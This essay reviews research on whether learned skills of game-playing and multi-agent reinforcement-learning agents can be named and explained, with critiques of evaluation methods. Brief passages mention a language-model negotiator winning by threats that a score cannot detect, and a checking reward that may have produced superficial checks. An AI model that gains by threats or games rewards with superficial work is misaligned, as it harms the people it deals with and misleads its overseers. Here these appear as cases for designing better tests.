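A game can guide skill discovery without anyone listing the skills. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) trains simulated robots to compete in pairs. Its method, GGSD, aims to produce a few skills that a person can use like the buttons on a game controller.

The experiments used four games. In one, four-legged ants tried to push each other out of an arena, and in another they tried to touch the opponent's body with a front leg. In the other two, a pair of robot arms played air hockey and a pair of humanoid robots boxed. Each robot played against a mixture of its own recent and older versions, so it couldn't succeed by learning to beat a single opponent.

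GGSD has the same two levels of policy as HSD, with five or six codes and a new choice every ten steps. The high-level policy trains on the game's reward, with a bonus for using a variety of codes. The low-level policy receives

*r* = (game reward) + *λ* log *q(z | s)*

where *q* is the decoder's estimate, as before, and *λ* is a small weight. In the pushing game, *λ* was 0.02. Being identified with certainty was therefore worth about 0.03 points more per step than being identified by a one-in-five guess, or almost two points per second. A win was worth 20 points.

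The high-level policy observes the whole game, but the low-level policy and the decoder receive only measurements of the robot's own body, such as its joint angles and speed. In the pushing and boxing games, the decoder also doesn't receive the robot's previous action. These restrictions stop the decoder from inferring the code from the opponent's position, and they encourage skills that look the same whoever the opponent is. A boxer's guard therefore consists of raising its arms, and the high-level policy must choose that skill when a punch is coming. In a cooperative game, the same design would rule out skills that adjust to a partner's movements from moment to moment.

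Rho and colleagues conclude more broadly that mutual information mainly determines which code stands for which behaviour, and that something else has to supply the behaviours. In DIAYN they come from random exploration, and in other methods from recordings of human movement or a task reward. GGSD relies on the need to beat an opponent, which makes moving, striking and blocking worthwhile. This would explain why the same kind of information reward can produce frozen poses in one system and punches in another.

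Their experiments fit this account but don't separate the effects of its two parts. They compared GGSD with methods that have no game, but they didn't train a version of GGSD without the information reward, and they don't report the decoder's accuracy. The game rewards also included terms that aren't part of the rules. For example, the boxers earned points for facing and approaching the opponent and lost points for jerky movements and for hitting themselves. These terms may be part of why the boxers look natural.

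To see what each skill did, the researchers held one code fixed for five seconds. The ants turned, walked and pushed, and the humanoid walked, punched and raised its arms as if to guard itself. Other training runs didn't always produce the same set of skills, but moving and striking appeared repeatedly.

### Scores from a model that describes videos

Rho and colleagues also wanted a number for how different the skills were in meaning. They recorded a five-second clip of each skill and had Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model that can process video, describe it in one sentence. A second model converted the sentences into lists of numbers, *e*₁ to *e*_K. The score is the average distance between all pairs:

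*D* = average over pairs of [1 − cos(*e*_i, *e*_j)]

If the model labelled a clip "no semantic meaning", every pair containing that clip counted as zero. GGSD scored higher than the three alternatives, DIAYN, METRA and DADS (a method that learns skills with predictable results), for all three types of robot. Its score was about twice the best alternative's for the ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher for the robot arm.

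The rule about meaningless clips has a large effect on the score. Five skills make ten pairs, but one meaningless clip leaves six pairs that can count, and two leave three. A method could score twice as high as another because it had one or two fewer skills that the model couldn't interpret, even if the remaining skills were equally varied. Having fewer such skills would be an advantage, but a count of meaningless clips would have been easier to interpret.

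The instructions to the model also differed between robots. For the ant, it had to answer "no semantic meaning" if it couldn't identify a task where the behaviour would be useful, so the score partly measures usefulness. For the robot arm, it had to say which part of the table the arm moved over, and to treat the clip as meaningless if the arm strayed too far away. Two arms held still over different corners of the table therefore have different meanings. Most of GGSD's arm skills were like this, and researchers would have called them frozen poses in a half-cheetah. The instructions may also favour GGSD, because air hockey gives an arm a reason to stay near the table.

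It isn't clear how far to trust the descriptions. In one example, the model describes GGSD's ant flipping itself over and getting back on its feet. In both ant games, a robot that falls loses at once, so the ant would have had little reason to learn this. The model may have misread the clip. People could check this by watching a sample of the clips, but Rho and colleagues don't report a comparison with human descriptions.

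### Five people at the controls

In a separate trial, five people, including two of the paper's authors, took over from the high-level policy and chose the codes themselves. They steered an ant through a maze, used an ant to push a cube, and steered the humanoid through another maze. The robots had not trained on any of these tasks. Each person read brief tips on the controls, practised for up to five minutes, and made five attempts at every task.

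They succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task. On average, the ant's maze took 83 seconds, pushing the cube took 62, and the humanoid's maze took 22. The trial used a different physics simulator from the one used in training, so the skills did not depend on the details of one simulator.

This is better evidence of meaning than the model's scores, because a person with five or six buttons has to anticipate roughly what each will do, and would struggle in a maze if the effects seemed arbitrary. But the trial was very small, with 21 successes in 25 attempts (84%). If the two authors succeeded every time, the other three people succeeded in only 11 of 15 attempts, or 73%. Nobody tried the tasks with skills from DIAYN or METRA, so the result doesn't show that GGSD's skills are easier to use than other skills.

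Steering also differs from decoding, which requires a person to infer the code from the movement. The participants knew which button they had pressed and could correct a mistake as soon as they saw the result, so they could have steered well without being able to decode a trajectory. The trial supports the idea that people can learn to use GGSD's skills, but it doesn't test whether they can name them from a trajectory.

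### One button, several effects

A skill is easiest to name if it always does the same thing. Rho and colleagues found that their skills didn't, because a code's effect could depend on what the robot had just been doing.

In air hockey, each code moved the arm to one part of the table and kept it there. Switching codes swept the arm across the table, and these sweeps hit the puck. A boxer that switched from skill 5 to skill 2 leaned backwards, which helped it avoid or absorb punches. Switching from skill 2 to skill 5 threw its weight forwards into a strong punch. The most useful behaviour came from switching between codes, so a list of what each code did separately would have left it out.

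Rho and colleagues suggest dividing the robot's states into a few regions. Within one region, such as standing upright, each code has a predictable effect. In another, such as leaning back, the same code may do something different. This lets a person do more with the same number of codes, but gives them more to learn. With six codes and two regions, there could be 12 effects to remember. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that too many regions would make the controls hard to understand.

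A decoder can identify a skill accurately even when the skill produces different behaviour in different situations. If code 1 makes a footballer shoot near the goal and pass in midfield, while code 0 makes the player dribble near the goal and tackle in midfield, a decoder that reads the player's position can learn all four combinations and never make a mistake. But a person who was told that code 1 means "shoot" would be wrong whenever the player was in midfield. Yang and colleagues required behaviour to be consistent or distinguishable, and these skills are distinguishable everywhere but consistent only within each part of the pitch.

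This also affects how to read the descriptions of GGSD's skills, which came from holding a code for five seconds. For the ants, that is 300 steps, or 30 consecutive choices of the same code. During a game, the high-level policy could switch codes after ten steps, a sixth of a second for an ant and a third of a second for a boxer. Rho and colleagues report how often the robots used each skill, but not how long they usually kept it. If the robots switched often, the clips show behaviour that seldom occurred in a match, and a spectator would have had little time to identify a skill before the next one began.

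### Who judged the skills?

The studies use different judges, and most of them stand in for a person who is trying to identify a skill:

| Study | Judge | What was judged |
|---|---|---|
| Klemsdal and colleagues | A measurement | How far each skill moved the robot |
| *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* | The researchers | Whether the skills looked alike |
| Hussonnois and colleagues | A program that simulated human labels | Which category a behaviour belonged to |
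| Rho and colleagues, diversity score | A model that describes videos | Whether the descriptions differed |
| Rho and colleagues, steering trial | Five people | Whether they could complete a task with the skills |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14 professional sports analysts | Which of two simulated plays looked more realistic |

The basketball study had the most qualified judges. The analysts compared plays from the network with rule-based labels against plays from two simpler networks, in 25 pairs for each. They preferred the network with labels in all 25 pairs against one simpler network, and in 15 pairs against the other, with four ties. This shows that the labels helped to produce convincing basketball, but nobody asked the analysts to work out a player's label from the movement, so we don't know whether they could have. Their comparisons also didn't include the network that had ignored its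 latent variable.

None of these studies asked people to watch a recording and identify the skill. The Diplomacy experiment comes closest, and most of its descriptions made people less accurate.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by showing viewers a few labelled clips of each skill and asking them to label new ones. With four equally common skills and 20 new clips, a viewer who guessed would get about five right on average, and ten or more only about 1.4% of the time. To test whether the names mean the same thing to different people, a second group could describe the skills in their own words, and a third could try to match those descriptions to clips.

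The clips should come from ordinary play and last as long as the agents usually keep a skill. The decoder should label the same clips from the same information. If the decoder got 95% right and the viewers got 40%, its success would depend mostly on differences the viewers had missed or had not learned to use. More practice could help distinguish these explanations, because viewers may learn to notice an unfamiliar movement but can't learn to see a difference that the video doesn't show.

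## Does knowing the skill explain why the agents act as they do?

Even if every viewer in such a test named the skill correctly, they might not know what triggered it, what it achieved for the team, or whether the player would use it with a different teammate. Answering those questions requires evidence of what would have happened under different conditions, and recordings of ordinary play often contain very little of that.

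### Two policies with the same recordings

A footballer trains with a teammate who always runs up the left when their team wins the ball. The footballer then runs up the right. At least two rules would produce this run. The footballer could be following a fixed rule to go right whenever the team wins the ball, or a responsive rule to go up whichever side the teammate leaves free.

| | With the usual teammate, who runs left | With a new teammate, who runs right |
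|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Runs right | Runs right and gets in the teammate's way |
| Responsive rule | Runs right | Runs left |

With the usual teammate, the two policies produce the same trajectories, so any decoder would label both "attack on the right". An observer could not tell which policy was playing from recordings of these matches, however many there were, but could tell from one attack with the new teammate. The label is accurate in both cases, but only the responsive player has learned to coordinate.

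Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument about agents built on language models. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A score based on the discount can't tell them apart, so they call for behavioural tests that can. Let *φ(π)* be the property of a policy *π* that someone cares about, such as whether it responds to teammates, and let *B(π)* be the result of a test. The test does its job if

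*φ(π*_A*)* ≠ *φ(π*_B*)* implies *B(π*_A*)* ≠ *B(π*_B*)*

even when both policies get the same score. For the negotiators, reading the transcripts would be enough. The footballers are a harder case because their recordings match as well as their scores, so the test has to include a change of teammate. Cherep and colleagues recommend building environments in which researchers can vary one detail and watch how the behaviour changes.

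How much a label explains also depends on where it came from. In a system like HSD, the code is an input to the low-level policy. If random assignment has shown that the code changes how players move, then "it retreated because it held code 2" is an explanation, but it leaves out why the high-level policy chose code 2 and what the low-level policy responds to during the retreat. A cluster found after training explains even less, since saying that a player retreated because its recording belongs to the retreating cluster only repeats that it retreated.

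### Overriding an agent's concepts

Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, wanted to distinguish agents that had learned to coordinate from agents that had found some other way to collect the reward. Their method, the concept bottleneck policy, forces an agent's information through a set of concepts that people have chosen. One part of the network turns the observation into estimates of facts, such as where a teammate is and which way it is facing. The other part picks an action from those estimates alone. Training minimises

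*L* = *L*_RL + *λ* *L*_C

where *L*_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, *L*_C measures the errors in the estimates, and *λ* sets the balance. The method needs the correct value of every concept during training, which a simulator can usually supply.

A researcher can then overwrite an estimate and measure how the reward changes. To test for coordination, the researcher replaces one agent's estimates about its teammate, in the simplest case with zeros. If the agent was coordinating, the team's reward should fall. This test could tell the two footballers apart without pairing either with a new teammate, because only the responsive player uses the teammate's position.

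*Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* became a chapter of *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, which gives the results in more detail. In cooperative tasks, the interventions distinguished teams that coordinated from teams whose members worked independently. Both agents in a coordinating pair relied heavily on which way the other was facing. Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself also identified lazy agents, presumably because disrupting an agent that contributes little has little effect on the team's performance.

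In capture the flag, the interventions showed that the two red players had different roles. One did worse only when the researcher overwrote its estimates about its own flag or the blue attacker, which identified it as a defender. The other depended on information about both flags and both opponents, and turned out to be the attacker. Yang and colleagues called HSD's code 2 defensive because of where players moved and what they did. Here, the label "defender" is based on what information the player needs, which comes closer to explaining why it acts as it does.

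The results of such interventions still need careful interpretation. A fall in reward shows that the policy uses an estimate, but not what it uses it for. An agent might use its teammate's position only to avoid bumping into it. Setting an estimate to zero can also mislead if zero stands for a real place on the map, because the agent may react to a teammate that isn't there. And the reward may hold steady even though the agent uses the information in an estimate, because it can work out the same information from another one.

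Human-chosen concepts also limit what researchers can find. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents learn their own concepts, and ties these to the game by training another network to rebuild each agent's observation from them. Each agent weights its concepts when it estimates the value of its actions, and the weights indicate which concepts matter most at that moment. A person still has to work out what the concepts mean, whereas a skill decoder names the skill but doesn't show how much it matters.

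### A script that wins as often as the policy

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, explain a team by turning its recordings into a timetable of joint actions. They trained teams with QMIX in four scenarios and recorded 1,000 games of each. A memory model grouped similar games and averaged the actions within short intervals. A second program kept only the actions that at least two agents had performed, and merged repeats. For a battle in StarCraft II between four tanks and four enemies, this produced the following timetable:

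| Steps | Joint action | Wai and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Move west | Getting away from the enemies |
| 4–6 | Move south and north | Spreading out |
| 7–9 | Move west | Getting away from the enemies |
| 10–12 | Move east | Advancing |
| 13–30 | Attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Concentrating fire on one enemy at a time |

Wai and colleagues then had the tanks follow the timetable in ten runs of 1,000 games. The timetable won 93.2% of them, against 93.7% for the trained policy, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. It therefore achieved more than 99% of the trained policy's performance, not 93% as the abstract says, which is the timetable's own win rate. Wai and colleagues report this comparison for only one of the four scenarios.

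Altering the timetable lowered the win rate. Sending the tanks west and north at steps 4–6, instead of south and north, lowered it to 88.1%. Adding a northward move at steps 7–9 lowered it to 69.9%, and removing the spreading moves lowered it to 19.8%. Beyond naming the skill, these results show how spreading out affects the win rate, at least for tanks that follow this script.

Winning equally often doesn't show that the script and the policy act for the same reasons. The script's tanks attack enemy 1 at step 13 wherever enemy 1 is. The trained tanks choose every action from what they observe, so they might attack enemy 1 because it is the closest, the weakest, or the first to come into range. The script works without this information because the scenario involves little randomness, so much the same thing happens at the same time in every game. If the enemies started somewhere else, the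 script and the policy would probably act differently. "Getting away from the enemies" is also the researchers' interpretation, since the script records only "west". Wai and colleagues leave adding information about the situation to future work.

Cherep and colleagues describe a precedent from research on walking robots. A fixed rhythm without sensor input was competitive with learned policies on the standard benchmarks. Under sensor noise, the learned policies got much worse while the rhythm kept working. The learned policies had depended on their sensors, which was not apparent from the similar benchmark scores.

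Wai and colleagues also had 31 people watch ten games, each first without the explanation and then with it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median ratings for the tank battle were 3.9 for clarity and 3.8 for usefulness. For a longer scenario with eight destinations, they were 4.0 and 3.9. One statement they rated was that the explanation "contains accurate information", but they could judge this only by comparing the timetable with the video. The researchers didn't ask them to predict what the tanks would do next, or in a different battle. Ratings are a poor substitute for such a test, because in the Diplomacy study the hypotheses that experts found most helpful improved the judges' accuracy least.

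### Looking inside the agents

Two policies that behave alike in every recording may still have different networks. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for signs that an agent keeps track of its partner's abilities. They paired the agent, in the cooking game Overcooked, with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve soup. The agent could tell its partner which job to do. It had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and training rewarded it only for the soup.

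The researchers then used linear probes to predict the partner's two speeds from the network's internal state. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. The probes did much worse on agents trained without the ability to assign jobs, even though those agents had met the same range of partners. They did worse on those agents than on agents that had trained with only one partner. Agents apparently learn to track a partner's abilities when they can use the information.

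Halfway through a game in another experiment, the researchers replaced a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients with one that was fast at serving. The team's production recovered after the swap, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing to mostly serving. Changing the teammate was the test proposed in the football example, and the agent behaved like the responsive player.

The swap shows that the agent's choices depend on its partner, and the probes show that its internal state contains the partner's speeds. Neither result shows that the agent uses this information to choose. It might follow a simpler cue, such as how long the current job has been taking. Editing the internal state would help to settle this. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest transplanting the state from an earlier game to see whether it helps an agent that meets the same partner again. Transplanting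 it from a game with a different partner would be a better test. If the agent then began by assigning jobs to suit the old partner, the transplanted state would be responsible.

Bush and colleagues made this kind of edit in their study of an agent that plays Sokoban alone. Their probes predicted how the agent would move and push boxes in the rest of the puzzle, so together the predictions looked like a plan. For each possible answer *k*, such as "from the left" or "never", a probe learns a list of numbers, *w*_k. The researchers added this list to the network's activations *g* for one square:

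*g′* = *g* + *w*_k

The researchers tried this on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, in which the agent could take a short or a long path. Without these edits, it took the short path. They added the list for "never" to squares on the short path, and the list for the appropriate direction to the start of the long path. In a second set of 200 levels, they used similar edits to try to make the agent push a box along a longer route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route.

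| What the edit was meant to change | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover edits to each of the network's three layers. Edits from trained probes were much more reliable than random edits, whose success varied widely from one random probe to another. Random edits sometimes worked, perhaps because disturbing the short route can be enough to divert the agent. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan the probes decoded also changed to the longer route.

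This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it shows that the agent acts on what the probes decode. Other results suggest that the agent forms its plans by searching for a solution. When the researchers made it wait for five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate. It also seemed to abandon some routes after finding that they were blocked. A team would be harder to study this way. Part of a joint plan might be in a teammate's network, and the teammate might respond to an edited agent in a way that hides the effect of the edit.

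### Predicting success is different from causing it

A label that predicts a result can also seem to explain it. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies single language-model agents that type commands into a computer. It uses "skill" for the ability to get one step right, such as installing a package or running a test, and "behaviour" for a pattern over several steps, such as checking the result before finishing. By these definitions, the "skills" that a skill decoder identifies in a footballer are closer to behaviours.

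They trained two kinds of classifier to tell from a trajectory whether the agent had solved its task. One received the task's category and a list of which skills had appeared, from a set of 60. The other received 12 features of the agent's behaviour. Both were scored on the measure that Jaderberg and colleagues used for their probes, where guessing gets 0.5. After reinforcement learning, the sk classifier scored about 0.55 and the behaviour classifier scored 0.74. Which skills an agent used therefore revealed very little about whether it succeeded, much less than how it went about the task.

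Some of the behaviour features may predict failure easily because they are symptoms of it rather than causes. For example, an agent that repeats the same command is probably already stuck.

Yao and colleagues tested this by changing the agents' behaviour. Checking before finishing and avoiding repetition were the two best predictors of success, so they trained one agent with an added reward for checking and another with a penalty for repetition. Both agents changed as intended, but only the penalty for repetition clearly improved performance. They conclude that checking is correlated with success but does not directly cause it. The reward may instead have encouraged superficial checks.

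The same mistake is easy to make with a team. Players might use an attacking skill more often in the matches they win because they have the ball more often. Making them use it more in other matches might not help.

### Herding without a reward for herding

We can also explain a behaviour by how it arises from the reward. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026), Mi, Li and colleagues trained simulated predators and prey. When a predator touched a prey, the predator gained a point and the prey lost one. Both received a small penalty for turning and accelerating. The reward had no term for grouping, yet in an open area with predators the prey drew together and moved in the same direction. "Herding" is a natural label for this, and it suggests that the prey are attracted to one another.

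Mi and colleagues first estimated how much each part of a prey's observation contributed to its actions. The position of the nearest predator had the most influence on how the prey turned. They then retrained the prey with some information removed. Prey that couldn't observe which way their neighbours were facing still moved together, but prey without information about relative positions did not. The retraining experiment shows what information prey need to learn to group, but it is less direct evidence about the original policy because retraining produces a new one.

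To examine the original policy, the researchers placed an imaginary prey at points all over the map and recorded how the policy would turn it at each point. The real agents couldn't detect the imaginary prey, so it didn't disturb them. On the resulting map, the direction of turning changed abruptly along certain lines. These lines followed the boundaries of a Voronoi diagram, where the two nearest predators are equally far away. The real prey gathered on the lines, moved with the lines as the predators moved, and returned after the researchers knocked them away.

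A prey that steps off such a line gets closer to one of the predators, so it has reason to stay on the line. Because all the prey use the same policy and avoid the same predators, they head for the same lines and end up together, which could happen without any attraction to one another. This explanation connects the reward to each prey's movements and those movements to the herd. Unlike the label "herding", it also predicts where the herd will go if someone moves the predators.

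Following boundaries doesn't explain everything that Mi and colleagues observed. Their prey also lined up in the same direction in an open area with no predators and no such boundaries. The researchers call this behaviour flocking, and it needs a different explanation.

### When a label is enough

Someone who defends decodability could accept all of this and reply that many jobs don't require an explanation. A person who monitors a team of warehouse robots may only need an accurate label showing that a robot has stopped fetching and started blocking an aisle. The decoder does have to stay accurate when conditions change, so its designers would need to test it with unfamiliar teammates and layouts.

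Choosing a teammate's skill requires even less understanding of the network. A player who switches a computer-controlled teammate to "defend" needs to know what the switch does, but not how the network produces the behaviour. After a few minutes of practice, people steered simulated robots through mazes this way. The player also finds out quickly if a label is wrong, because setting the skill code is an intervention whose effect they can see.

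Labels can also help researchers decide where to look for an explanation. In HSD's matches, for example, a researcher could find moments when a player held an attacking code while the opponents had the ball, then replay them with a different teammate or code. Cherep and colleagues similarly propose using behavioural tests to find a pattern and studies of the network to work out what produces it.

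Decoding can give a researcher a reason to look further only if the recordings contain something unusual. In matches with the usual teammate, a decoder would label every run by both footballers "attack on the right", so the researcher would see nothing to investigate. A difference would first appear after somebody changed the teammate and the decoder labelled a run by the responsive player "attack on the left".
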